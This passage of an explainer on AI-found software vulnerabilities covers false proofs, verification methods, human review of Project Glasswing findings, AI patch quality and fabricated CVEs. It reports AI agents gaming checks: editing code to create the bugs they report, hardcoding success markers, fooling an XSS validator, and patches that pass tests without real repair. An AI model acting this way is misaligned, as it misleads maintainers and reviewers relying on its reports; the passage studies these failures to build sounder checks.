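| Codex (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 82 | 47 | 9 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 14 | 62 | 28 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 4 | 61 | 33 |

Claude Code offered a proof for 94 of the true reports and 92 of the false ones, so a proof was almost no evidence that a report was true. It multiplied the odds by only about 1.02. A proof from AnyPoC multiplied them by about 5 when AnyPoC ran on Claude Code and about 16 when it ran on Codex. The comparison somewhat favours AnyPoC, because it had already rejected half of the false reports. But the other 48 came from public bug trackers, and AnyPoC still rejected 40 of them on Claude Code and 47 on Codex.

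Spending more on the plain agent didn't close the gap. A second run of Claude Code brought the cost per report close to AnyPoC's, about $5. Counting a report as proved if either run succeeded raised the number of valid proofs from 43 to 56, but 132 reports still had only invalid proofs.

False proofs take several forms. In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2025 to attack 20 known flaws in Java programs. Each proof had to print a success marker, and the system accepted a proof in 116 of 338 runs. Only 65 of those proofs reached the vulnerable code. Some of the false proofs had the expected result written into them. Others attacked their own imitation of the vulnerable code, or printed the success marker even after their own check had failed. One was supposed to create a file by injecting a command, but it created the file through the program's normal functions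 and reported success.

Cloudflare saw agents edit the source code so that their exploits worked, then report the bugs they had just created. Other agents wrote tests that proved only what was true by definition, such as that exec(), a function for running commands, runs commands. Others built working exploits that required the attacker to already have the access the exploit provided, such as write access to a database in order to write to it.

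A proof can also detect its own activity by accident. In Agarwal's work on wolfSSL, one proof was meant to detect a leak involving a nonce, a number that a cryptographic operation should use only once. The proof computed a nonce of its own and detected that computation instead of a leak from the library. A reviewer who sees only that the test succeeded has no reason to doubt it. Agarwal concludes that adversarial review catches errors of reasoning but not errors in an experiment.

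XBOW's agents made similar mistakes. One tried to read a server's password file, but misplaced quotation marks made it read the file on its own machine. Another got past a validator for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in the browser of someone visiting a trusted site. The validator opened a web address and waited for a pop-up message. The agent supplied an address beginning with "javascript:", which makes a browser run the code that follows, so the message appeared without any flaw in the site.

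A genuine crash in the right library can still be caused by a mistake in the harness, the small program through which a fuzzer usually calls the library's functions. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports that AI-written harnesses for 11 projects uncovered 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes. Many of the false crashes came from calling internal functions with invalid arguments or without the required preparation. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) describes maintainers who had received many such reports from earlier tools, with crash records that looked legitimate even though the defect was in the harness.

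### Making a proof harder to fake

The simplest way to stop an agent from adding the flaw it claims to have found is to run the test on an unmodified copy of the program, as Cloudflare does for every confirmed finding. Similar cheating occurs with smart contracts, where a proof may redefine a key function of the program it attacks. *SmartPoC* (2025) uses fixed rules to remove such changes before running the proof, but warns that subtle ones may get through.

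Firefox displays websites in a restricted process, and Mozilla makes an exception for attacks that assume an attacker has already taken over that process. To test whether the attacker could then break out, Mozilla lets the agent change Firefox's code, provided that the changed code runs only inside the restricted process, because a real attacker in that position could run any code there.

A rule like this works only if someone has stated where the boundary is. Before filing a finding, Cloudflare's finders must therefore name the attacker and the boundary or assumption the attack breaks. This rules out findings that assume an attacker who already has write access to the database. The ordinary code that checks the cited files also confirms that the test and patch are valid code, but it can't check whether the threat model makes sense.

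AnyPoC adds a second run by a separate agent that can't see the first agent's reasoning. This checker decides what evidence the flaw should produce, then reruns the proof in a clean workspace. It must trust its own results over the logs it received. In one case, the report claimed that a program cut a large number short and could overflow as a result. The checker tried several settings, never saw the expected error, and rejected the proof. It also judges whether a real user or attacker could create the same conditions, which is a matter of opinion.

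Tools can also record which lines a proof executes. When Gezgin's system required proofs to reach a particular dangerous operation, the share of accepted proofs that missed the real flaw fell from 58% to 33%. The requirement came with extra guidance about the code, which may account for some of the drop. A proof that reaches the vulnerable line may still not trigger the flaw, since harmless uses of a program may execute the same line.

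Running the test before and after a fix exposes some fake proofs that these checks miss. Agarwal's wolfSSL proof would have kept reporting a leak after any repair to the library, because it was measuring its own work rather than the library's. But the comparison doesn't catch a bad threat model. If a test fails because exec() exists, deleting exec() would make it pass, just as a real repair would with a valid test.

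Some flaws have no fully mechanical check. *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?* (Ciccone, 2026) explains that most of XBOW's validators follow fixed rules, but those for complex business-logic flaws compare the result with a generated threat model. A mistake in that model can produce a false confirmation even though the attack ran exactly as described.

### When a real flaw does not reproduce

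AnyPoC's stricter checks also made it give up on 28 of the 96 true reports with Claude Code and 33 with Codex. The chance that an abandoned report describes a real flaw depends on how many of the original reports were real. At these rates, about 8% of abandoned reports would be real if 20 of 100 candidates were real, and nearly 60% if 80 of 100 were.

The environment needed to test a finding is often missing. A flaw may appear only on one operating system, with a certain device attached, or with settings that exist only on the company's own servers. Cloudflare lets its agents add what they lack to a "wishlist", and once a person supplies the item, the system can rerun the task. By June 2026, the agents had added 25,472 entries across 128 repositories, including a request for a FreeBSD virtual machine to confirm a proof.

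A test that never ran can be mistaken for one that found nothing. Cloudflare found that when a model provider's service failed temporarily, the error message sometimes arrived as ordinary text, and its system would have logged the task as complete. It now checks for such messages and reruns any search that ends with no findings. OpenAI had to sort out missing software and configuration differences before it could tell whether a finding didn't reproduce or the test couldn't run properly.

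Timing can also hide a flaw. If two parts of a program interfere with each other in one run out of 1,000, a hundred independent runs will miss the problem about 90% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. A better test can make the interference more likely, as Mozilla's did by sending thousands of certificate fingerprints. The agent may also have chosen a poor input, as with lcms2, where the attack at first seemed to need an impractically large file.

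Tools differ in how they treat a finding they fail to prove by running code. Cloudflare's stated rule is to treat a finding without a working proof as fake, although its system also has a category for plausible findings that someone needs to reproduce by hand. OpenAI says that in Codex Security the finding stays "unvalidated", and engineers can read the logs and try again. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* describes a similar rule for repairs, in which the tool records what remains unproved if it can't safely build a reliable test.

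Flaws in business logic are harder to test because the program may be doing exactly what its code specifies. If an online shop accepts the same voucher twice, nothing crashes, and a tester must know the shop's rules to see the problem. Planted secrets help when a flaw exposes private information, but not when an attacker changes something instead of reading it. XBOW used such secrets to find a way around the access controls in Redmine, a project-management program.

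Other flaws matter only in combination with another that nobody has found. Mozilla's agents reported that a compromised website process could send any image to Firefox's privileged process, which would decode it as wallpaper. An attacker could escape the restricted website process this way only if the image decoder also had a flaw. There was no complete attack to run, but Mozilla fixed the problem anyway.

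## What do human reviewers still decide?

Mozilla fixed the wallpaper problem without a working attack. Someone had to judge that the route was dangerous enough to close, which no test could have determined. People still make five decisions of this kind about AI-generated findings: whether a working trigger is a vulnerability or only a bug, how severe it is, whether to overrule a check that rejected it, whether and how to disclose it, and whether to merge a fix.

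The most detailed public record of reviewers' decisions comes from Project Glasswing. Anthropic started the project in April 2026 so that defenders could use Mythos Preview before attackers had models of similar ability. About 50 partner organisations use the model to search their own software for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic searches open-source projects. The figures on reviewers' decisions come from the open-source searches.

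### How Project Glasswing reviews a finding

The review starts from a list of candidates, which includes every distinct crash or suspected flaw a Claude model has produced. Anthropic passes candidates to the six outside firms, prioritizing candidates rated high or critical. A firm then reproduces and rates each one and writes up the real bugs for the maintainer.

In Anthropic's May 2026 results, 90.6% of the 1,752 findings rated high or critical proved real, but only 62.4% kept that rating. The model identified real bugs much more reliably than it rated their severity.

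By 2 November, Anthropic had counted 37,966 candidates from Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. This isn't clearly an improvement on May's 90.6%, which covers only findings that the model rated high or critical. The 94.2% rate also can't be applied to the other 31,590 candidates, because the firms don't choose what to review at random.

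Only 1,862 findings had reached maintainers through the firms. Many confirmed bugs were still waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. Another 3,225 findings went directly to maintainers without an outside firm's check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed results. Anthropic warns that these may include false positives.

A message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) quotes the dashboard as it stood on 22 May, so the two dates can be compared:

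| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without an outside firm's check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Findings known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reports that went to maintainers without the firms' review fell from 71% to 63%, so in most cases the maintainer is still the first person outside Anthropic to judge the finding. The share known to be patched rose from 6% to 12%. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure of impact than its own true-positive rate, but a slow one.

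### Bug or vulnerability

The true-positive rate includes duplicates of known bugs and "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to repair, for example because they fall outside the project's threat model or because the code isn't normally reachable. Anthropic includes them because a firm can tell whether a bug exists, but only the maintainer can say whether the project will act on it, and that answer comes later. The 94.2% rate therefore mainly measures the first of a finding's five claims, that the code behaves as described. A finding can still count as a true positive if its claims about reach, trust boundary or novelty are wrong.

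In the photo program, a firm could import the crafted picture, watch the detector stop the program at line 212 and mark the finding as real. The maintainers might reply that, under their security policy, users should import only their own folders. The firm and the maintainers would each be right by their own definition of a real finding.

Human reviewers can reject findings that an AI has labelled confirmed. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer to have Mythos search the program for vulnerabilities, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. The resulting report listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) was amused by the word "confirmed", since only the AI had confirmed them. After some hours of work, curl's security team accepted only one of the five as a vulnerability.

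Five findings are too few to give a rate. But Stenberg also describes a batch of 45 reports, of which the team accepted 5 as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as "just bugs", while 3 weren't bugs at all. The precision of that batch is 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91%, about the same as Glasswing's rate, if any real bug counts. So a reported precision above 90% can be accurate even when a maintainer is right that hardly any of the reports matter.

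Projects also change their criteria for what counts as a vulnerability. curl has decided to raise its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities gradually, so a far-fetched case that qualifies this year could be treated as an ordinary bug next year. OpenSSL's maintainers merged one of Agarwal's repairs as a security fix, but it received no CVE because nobody had identified a way to trigger the flaw remotely. The CVE status of two of his wolfSSL fixes is in dispute.

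### Checking Glasswing's ledger

Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's figures, because the details of a flaw stay secret while users are still exposed to it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" in the May data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger as a partial check on its findings. For each finding that it has reported or plans to report, it writes a file containing the project, the location in the code, a description, steps to reproduce the flaw, the severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm, and a fingerprint of the proof of concept. At first it publishes only the file's hash. After the disclosure window closes, it publishes the file too, and anyone can recompute the hash to see whether the text has changed, though a match doesn't show that the finding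 was right. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that if a firm later revises its rating, the published record shows both versions.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reviewed the ledger for VulnCheck in September, when it had 2,736 entries, of which 202 were fixed, 245 withdrawn and 2 marked as duplicates. Garrity argued that having more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones casts doubt on the true-positive rate, which Anthropic then put at 91.4%.

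A true-positive rate that counts duplicates can be accurate even when many of the reports are useless. That is a better objection than pointing to the ledger's withdrawn entries and few fixes, which don't directly show that the rate is wrong. The rate covers only findings that a firm reviewed, while the ledger also contains findings that went straight to maintainers. Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when someone edits its details, because the edited file gets a new hash and a new entry. And few fixes after five months may only mean that fixing takes time.

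Garrity's criticism of the bookkeeping was better supported. The dashboard listed 421 findings as patched while the ledger listed 202, and Anthropic's definitions don't obviously explain the difference. The main ledger had 82 CVE numbers, while Anthropic's separate list of CVEs had 70. Some other mismatches are harmless. By November, for instance, Anthropic counted 733 advisories but only 629 patched findings. An advisory can come before a patch, and one finding can have several identifiers. For example, a FreeBSD flaw on the list has two CVE numbers.

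Garrity suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger carefully enough, and Anthropic's next corrections partly support this. The November update lowered the totals for reports to maintainers, acknowledgements from maintainers, and reports Anthropic had sent directly. Anthropic had found that many of the reported findings duplicated its other findings, and it stopped counting them, along with some it had withdrawn. The ledger Garrity examined had only two entries marked as duplicates. The May column in the table above predates this correction, so it may also include duplicates.

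### How severe it is

A finding in the ledger can have three severity ratings. Claude assigns one when it first analyses the flaw, a firm assigns another if it reviews the finding, and the maintainer may assign a third, usually in a published advisory. Garrity compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' for findings that had both. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

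These percentages imply that maintainers kept between 47% and 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings. The share is 56% (51.3 ÷ 91.5) if they never raised a rating, and 47% if they raised all of the 8.5% of findings that Claude had rated lower. The firms in the May results kept 69% of the ratings on findings that they judged real. Both results are good evidence that Claude rates findings too high by the standards of maintainers and firms, but the two sets of findings differ, so the gap between the results is weak evidence that maintainers are stricter.

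Garrity's comparison covers an early and selected part of the ledger. Maintainers' ratings exist mostly for flaws that received an advisory, which leaves out any finding that the maintainer dismissed altogether. The ratings also arrive late. The nine newest reported entries on the November dashboard all had a "high" from Claude and a "high" from a firm, but none yet had a maintainer's rating. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data that helps customers decide which flaws to deal with first, so it benefits if they distrust Anthropic's ratings. Anthropic has the opposite interest, but its own May figures point the same way as Garrity's.

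Garrity guesses that Claude's ratings come from a generic prompt instead of one written by a specialist. This is hard to test because the ledger doesn't include the assumptions behind each rating, such as whether the attacker needs an account or the victim has to click on something. If it did, a maintainer who disagreed with a "high" rating could see which assumption was wrong.

A lower rating isn't always better, either. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Claude model found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and that Mozilla rated 14 of them high. Mozilla assumes that certain memory errors are exploitable, while a project that waits for evidence of an attack might rate the same errors lower. The right rating also depends on how people use the software. The photo program's flaw dropped to medium because the victim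 has to save the picture and import its folder. A reviewer who knows that newspapers import folders from strangers every day might restore the higher rating.

### Whether to overrule a rejection

Rejected findings usually reach nobody who could object, so someone has to go back and look for the wrong rejections. Agarwal drew up a list of the decisions in his own system and judged how far software could take each of them over:

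| Decision | Agarwal's assessment |
|---|---|
| Overruling a wrong rejection | Needs a person |
| Writing new rules for the method | Needs a person |
| Choosing the project and the part of it to search | Partly automatable |
| Supplying specialist knowledge | Partly automatable |
| Routing disclosures and negotiating severity | Partly automatable |
| Passing work between different model families | Partly automatable |
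| Applying rules that someone has already written | Fully automatable |

This is one operator's judgement after a month's work, and he didn't measure how well a model would do at each task. The table also leaves out two decisions discussed here, whether a bug was a vulnerability and whether to merge the fix, because the maintainers made them.

Agarwal derived 56 rules from the OpenSSL campaign, each from a specific mistake or near miss, and about 30 of them carried over directly to wolfSSL. Agents could follow a rule once it existed, but someone first had to notice the problem, such as a proof that had measured its own activity, and recognize it as a general danger.

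A person is also needed to overrule a rejection, for a similar reason. In the lcms2 case, every agent had rejected the flaw, so nothing in the system triggered another review. As a partial remedy, Agarwal suggests that after every unanimous rejection, a new agent that hasn't seen the discussion should try to confirm the finding, but he hasn't tested this. It would lead to more false positives, since an agent told to confirm findings will confirm some that are false, though a test could catch many of those.

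People can't recheck every rejection, so a good way to choose is to start with the stated reasons. A reviewer who reads that the lcms2 flaw seemed to need a huge file can ask whether anyone searched for a smaller one. A rejection that cites a check on every path is less doubtful, if the citations are correct.

### Whether and how to disclose

Even when everyone agrees that a flaw is real, someone has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and when. By convention, finders publish the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens sooner. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies this convention to open-source software and to closed-source software that the company has permission to test.

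Someone still has to decide when to send the first private report, because the deadline doesn't settle it. Waiting for a full review protects maintainers from false alarms but leaves real flaws unpatched for longer. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed findings, rated high or critical, that it had not yet reported. Garrity found 18 published findings that already had a patch when Anthropic reported them, so those reports came too late to be useful. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to write patches. Others ask for unreviewed findings and accept the false positives so they can hear sooner.

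Reporters also choose which version of the software to report on. Agarwal's system works on the latest stable release because maintainers routinely reject findings against unreleased code. Maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory. Some ship a fix without one, which avoids drawing attackers' attention but gives users less reason to update quickly. These choices depend on the people involved and what they have agreed to, and a program that only reads the source code has no information about either.

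### Whether to merge a fix

In the photo program, at least four different patches would stop the 300-byte test picture from overflowing its 256-byte space:

1. Reject any picture that declares 300 bytes or more. Pictures that declare 257 to 299 bytes still cause the overflow.
2. Refuse to import a folder if any picture in it is too large. This closes the hole, but users can no longer import the sound pictures beside it.
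3. Add the existing header check to the folder import. This closes the only open route, but the next programmer to call the copying function may open another.
4. Check the length inside the copying function itself. This removes the flaw.

A benchmark that only reruns the supplied picture scores all four as successes. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an AI-written patch may prevent the crash without fixing its cause, and that benchmarks frequently fail to distinguish such a patch from a real repair.

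That difference underlies a dispute between the password-manager company 1Password and Trail of Bits. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six recent vulnerabilities in open-source software, including Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. They chose only flaws whose official repair had made non-trivial changes to several files, functions or code paths. All six were disclosed between March and May 2026, a range chosen so that the models were unlikely to have seen the repairs in training.

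Each model made 540 attempts per flaw, with nine prompts and three sets of working conditions, for 6,480 patches in all. The team excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked up the official patch. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the rest:

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
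| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches in the first two groups were fragile in the same way as the third patch to the photo program. In Spring AI, for example, an attacker's text could reach a component that evaluates it as an expression. Many patches made only particular characters in the text harmless. A sound repair replaces the component with a restricted one, which protects against other dangerous text too.

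Trail of Bits replied in September. According to the summary in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), an Open Source Security Foundation guide, the company found that some prompts specified the wrong fix or ruled out running tests, and that the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. It also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit, excluding those that seemed to copy the official repair.

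The 86% figure is the share of patches that stop one known attack. The 26% figure is the share that close every known attack route, add no new flaw and leave the rest of the program working as before. The two figures also cover different numbers of patches, so subtracting one from the other does not give the share of deceptive fixes. Trail of Bits itself says that 86% is far too generous as a measure of full repair.

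The complaint about the prompts is partly justified. 1Password deliberately included wrong guidance, to imitate developers who misunderstand a bug, and averaged those attempts into its headline figure. The models produced a clean fix 15% of the time with wrong guidance and 31% of the time with vetted, correct information. So the bad prompts lowered the result, but removing them still leaves it far below 86%. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (Ottenheimer, 2026) quotes a success rate of 65.0% from the August version of 1Password's paper, which casts some doubt on the gain from correct guidance. This figure and the 31% presumably cover different sets of prompts.

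Ottenheimer's post is hostile, but it points out a weakness that the paper also reports. The two models graded their own patches and each other's, and these automatic grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. The official fix for the Linux flaw "Copy Fail", which served as the answer key, contained a small counting error that the kernel's developers corrected in the next change. Of 783 patches for that flaw, 248 repeated the error, and the graders noticed it in only 24 of those. For the Chrome flaw, the graders also passed many patches that moved the problem elsewhere. These mistakes would make the 26% too high, while the restrictions on the models would make it too low, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

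Neither side is neutral. 1Password published the study as its new research team's first project. Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner in a patching project and reports submitting 64 proposed code changes in the first week (*Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026). The 1Password paper criticises two patches from that project. Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, points out in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026) that the paper's three authors did too, and faults the paper for arithmetic errors and for ignoring earlier research.

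Other measurements fall between the two figures. *PatchBench* (2026) gave agents 213 repair tasks in C and C++ programs, altered the code so that remembered fixes wouldn't help, and tested the patches with more than the original exploit. According to Wheeler's guide, the agents succeeded about half the time, the best one solved 59% of the tasks, and 67 tasks were not solved by any agent. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tracked progress on a fixed set of 63 flaws. A 2025 agent repaired 33 correctly, and the best early-2026 configurations repaired about 45. 1Password's models are no longer the newest, so its 26% probably understates what current models can do, even on complex flaws.

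The studies don't show that people would do better. 1Password measured no human success rate, and human maintainers made the counting error in the Linux repair. But a maintainer is responsible for the code afterwards and knows what it is supposed to do. A reviewer needs that knowledge to spot the second and third patches in the list above.

That knowledge also makes the review expensive. 1Password paid two to three dollars per attempt, which doesn't include the cost of confirming that a patch is complete. Wheeler quotes the paper's argument that anyone who understands a complex flaw well enough to judge a patch could often have written a good one. For such flaws, an AI-written patch may save a reviewer little time. Anthropic advised 1Password to verify patches by running them instead of reading them, and to keep experts in the software as the final reviewers for now.

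### What an approval gate should show

An approval gate is the point where a tool stops and waits for a person's decision. If it shows only a summary and an "approve" button, the reviewer has to trust the model or repeat the whole investigation. Each decision needs its own evidence. For the photo program, a useful gate would show:

| Decision | Evidence for the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability or bug? | The attacker is a stranger who sends a picture. The passage of the project's security policy that covers imported files appears beside the claim. |
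| How severe? | The preconditions (the victim saves the picture, then imports the folder), with each assessor's rating and reasons |
| Overrule a rejection? | The header check that one verifier relied on, and the list of callers, including the one that skips it |
| Disclose? | The recipient, the exact text, the version tested, and the result of a search for earlier reports and existing fixes |
| Merge the fix? | The change itself, every caller it affects, and test results for the supplied picture, for other sizes and for ordinary pictures |

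The files behind Anthropic's ledger already contain much of this, including the exact version of the code, the flaw's location and the steps to reproduce it. They also record unknown fields as empty instead of leaving them out. A gate should do the same, because "no earlier report found" and "nobody searched" should lead to different decisions.

Hashes could also tie an approval to the version the reviewer read. In the ledger, any edit to a finding's details produces a new hash. If a gate stored the hash of the approved report or patch, a version later changed by an agent would not match it, and the tool would have to require a new approval. Approval to send a private report should not count as approval to publish the flaw or merge a fix, since the three actions can do different kinds of harm.

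Reviewers need to know how a test was run to judge its result. The exploit no longer worked after 86% of the patches that Trail of Bits counted, but a reviewer who saw only that result would have approved many bad patches. At the sign-off gate, reviewers should see which inputs the tool tried, whether the project's own tests ran, and which model or person graded the outcome. A single test with a 280-byte picture would have exposed the mistake in the first patch to the photo program.

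## Can people keep up with the volume?

Human approval takes up reviewers' time even when the process is good, and the number of reports is growing faster than the number of people who can judge them. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular open-source project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects now get hundreds at once. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers, cites a count of 88,601 new CVE entries by 29 October 2026, 125% more than by the same date in 2025. Evans (2026) reports in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that more projects on GitHub are opening private channels for vulnerability reports, and that researchers are using them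 at record scale. Yet nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two low-paid maintainers, according to Ferreira's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (2026).

### What happened at curl

AI-generated reports have overloaded curl's maintainers twice, first when most of the reports were false and again when most were accurate. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the slides of an October talk, examines one of the false ones. The supposedly vulnerable function didn't exist, and the reported crash didn't happen. The report included detailed debugger output, down to the contents of the processor's registers, from a session nobody had run. Each such report took hours to validate, according to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026).

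At the time, curl had a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. It ended the bounty at the end of January 2026 and moved its reports from HackerOne, a platform that manages such programmes, to GitHub. curl (2026) called the move a mistake and went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

The reports kept coming, but they were now much better. Stenberg describes few invented reports and many that are technically correct but often wrong about security. Only 5 of the 45 reports in his batch identified vulnerabilities. Duplicates also increased.

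The models were also improving when the bounty ended, so the end of the bounty may not fully explain the better quality. Catanzaro (2026), in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, describes the same change at GNOME, a desktop system for Linux, where most AI-generated reports were bad for most of 2025 and most are now "pretty good".

Better reports haven't reduced the work. Stenberg says each report takes hours to days, and higher-quality reports take longer, presumably because a reviewer can't reject them at the first false statement. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. In June, curl announced it would stop accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg lists more than two dozen other projects under the same strain, including Django, Wireshark and the Linux kernel.

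### Why bounties attract more reports than people can handle

A bounty that pays only for real flaws can still attract false reports, because the maintainers, not the sender, spend the time rejecting them. Suppose an AI-written report costs a dollar to produce and has a 1% chance of earning $500. It earns $5 on average, so sending a hundred makes sense even though about 99 will be false. If each false report takes half an hour to reject, the maintainers spend about 50 hours on them.

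The Internet Bug Bounty, a crowdfunded programme that HackerOne has run since 2013, had stricter rules than most. It paid only after a project's maintainers had confirmed, fixed and published a flaw, and it gave them 20% of the reward. Such a rule can't help much if nobody has time to fix the flaws. HackerOne (2026) stopped taking new submissions on 27 March, saying the reason was that there were more findings than capacity to fix them, rather than false reports.

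The pause also affected projects that relied on the programme's money. The Node.js project, which makes software for running JavaScript on servers, announced in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* that it was ending the rewards it had offered since 2016. In July, GitHub split its own bounty into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports, as Hale (2026) describes in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

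Even without a bounty, people have reasons to send weak reports. GitHub points out that they may get a CVE or some publicity, while the maintainer has to deal with the report.

### Fifty-four flaws that didn't exist

In July 2026, a new GitHub account published dozens of vulnerability advisories, many of them about SQLite, a widely used database engine. The flaws had CVE numbers. The NVD rated several of them critical, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA agreed.

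*SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) describes how the security company JFrog tested six of the entries. JFrog compiled the official SQLite releases in isolated containers with AddressSanitizer and ran each attack exactly as published. None caused a crash. Three ran as ordinary database queries, and SQLite rejected the other three as malformed. One advisory cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with only 2,706 lines. Another described a fix in version 3.51.3, but the relevant file was unchanged from 3.51.2.

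JFrog then examined 55 advisories from the account and concluded that 54 were entirely made up. The other described a real bug. The evidence that a language model wrote the advisories is weaker, because it comes from a tool that can only estimate whether a text is AI-generated.

The entries got into the CVE catalogue because nobody had to test them. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the catalogue, has a public form on which almost anyone can describe a flaw and propose a severity score. No later step requires a proof of concept, and the NVD cut back its analysis in February 2024 when it could no longer keep up. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, calls this process an honour system. Organisations that assign CVE numbers for other people's software often lack the funding, the software or the technical details to check a claim.

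Entries that described no real flaw still received severity scores. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, first gave one of the six entries the maximum score of 10.0 and then lowered it to 7.6, when the correct response was to reject the entry.

MITRE rejected the whole batch on 31 July, two days after SQLite's author had publicly warned about it. It acted that quickly only because several outside organisations had investigated. A less famous project might have waited much longer for help. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, Hipp (2026) complains that MITRE never contacted the project and that it demands far more proof to remove an entry than to add one.

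Simple checks would have caught many of the false entries. According to Hipp, the Linux company SUSE ran many of the entries through Claude, which classified them as "fabricated". A program that looked up the cited functions and lines would have caught at least three of the six that JFrog tested. Without such checks, false entries can spread to other tools. Berger warns that an AI agent told to repair one of these flaws might change working code to fix a problem that isn't there, and Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, considers such agents the most likely to be affected.

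### Why a backlog keeps growing

Filtering out false reports saves a lot of time at first, but the savings shrink as precision rises. Suppose the photo program's maintainers have 30 hours a week for security work. They need half an hour to judge a report and another three hours to fix a real flaw. If r real flaws arrive each week and the reports have precision P, the team receives r ÷ P reports in total, and:

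hours needed per week = r × (0.5 ÷ P + 3)

These invented figures show how the workload changes:

| Situation | Real reports | False reports | Judging | Fixing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check before reporting | 4 | 36 | 20 h | 12 h | 32 h |
| A check removes most false reports | 4 | 4 | 4 h | 12 h | 16 h |
| Better models find more flaws | 12 | 3 | 7.5 h | 36 h | 43.5 h |
| The same, with a perfect check | 12 | 0 | 6 h | 36 h | 42 h |
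| Imperfect check, but each real report brings a good fix | 12 | 3 | 7.5 h | 12 h | 19.5 h |

The first check raises precision from 10% to 50% and halves the work. Then finders improve and report three times as many real flaws. Precision rises to 80%, but the team now needs 43.5 hours and has only 30. Removing every remaining false report would save only 1.5 hours.

The backlog therefore grows by 13.5 hours every week. After ten weeks it holds 135 hours of work, and a new report has to wait about four and a half weeks. The backlog will keep growing until fewer reports arrive, each one takes less time, or more people help.

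The last row assumes that reviewing a supplied fix takes one hour instead of three. Supplied fixes help a project that spends most of its time writing fixes, but at curl, judging reports is the slow part. If judging a report took three hours and fixing a flaw took half an hour, the 15 reports in the third row would take 51 hours, and supplied fixes could save at most 6 of those hours. Such a project would benefit more from evidence that an attacker can cross a trust boundary.

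Reports arrive unevenly, so they can be delayed even when the team has enough time on average. In a simple model of a queue, with random arrivals and varying amounts of work, the average number of jobs waiting or in progress is u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. That average is 1 job when the team uses 50% of its capacity, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. A team that is busy 95% of the time has little spare capacity to handle a sudden batch of a hundred reports.

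Finding flaws costs too little to limit the number of findings. Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security in which a scan of an application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, triage would take 1,780 hours, or about 44 working weeks, and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including the cost of fixing any flaws. Contrast Security sells security products, and many of the findings might take less than half an hour, but even at three minutes each, triage would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

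### Reports that come with a fix

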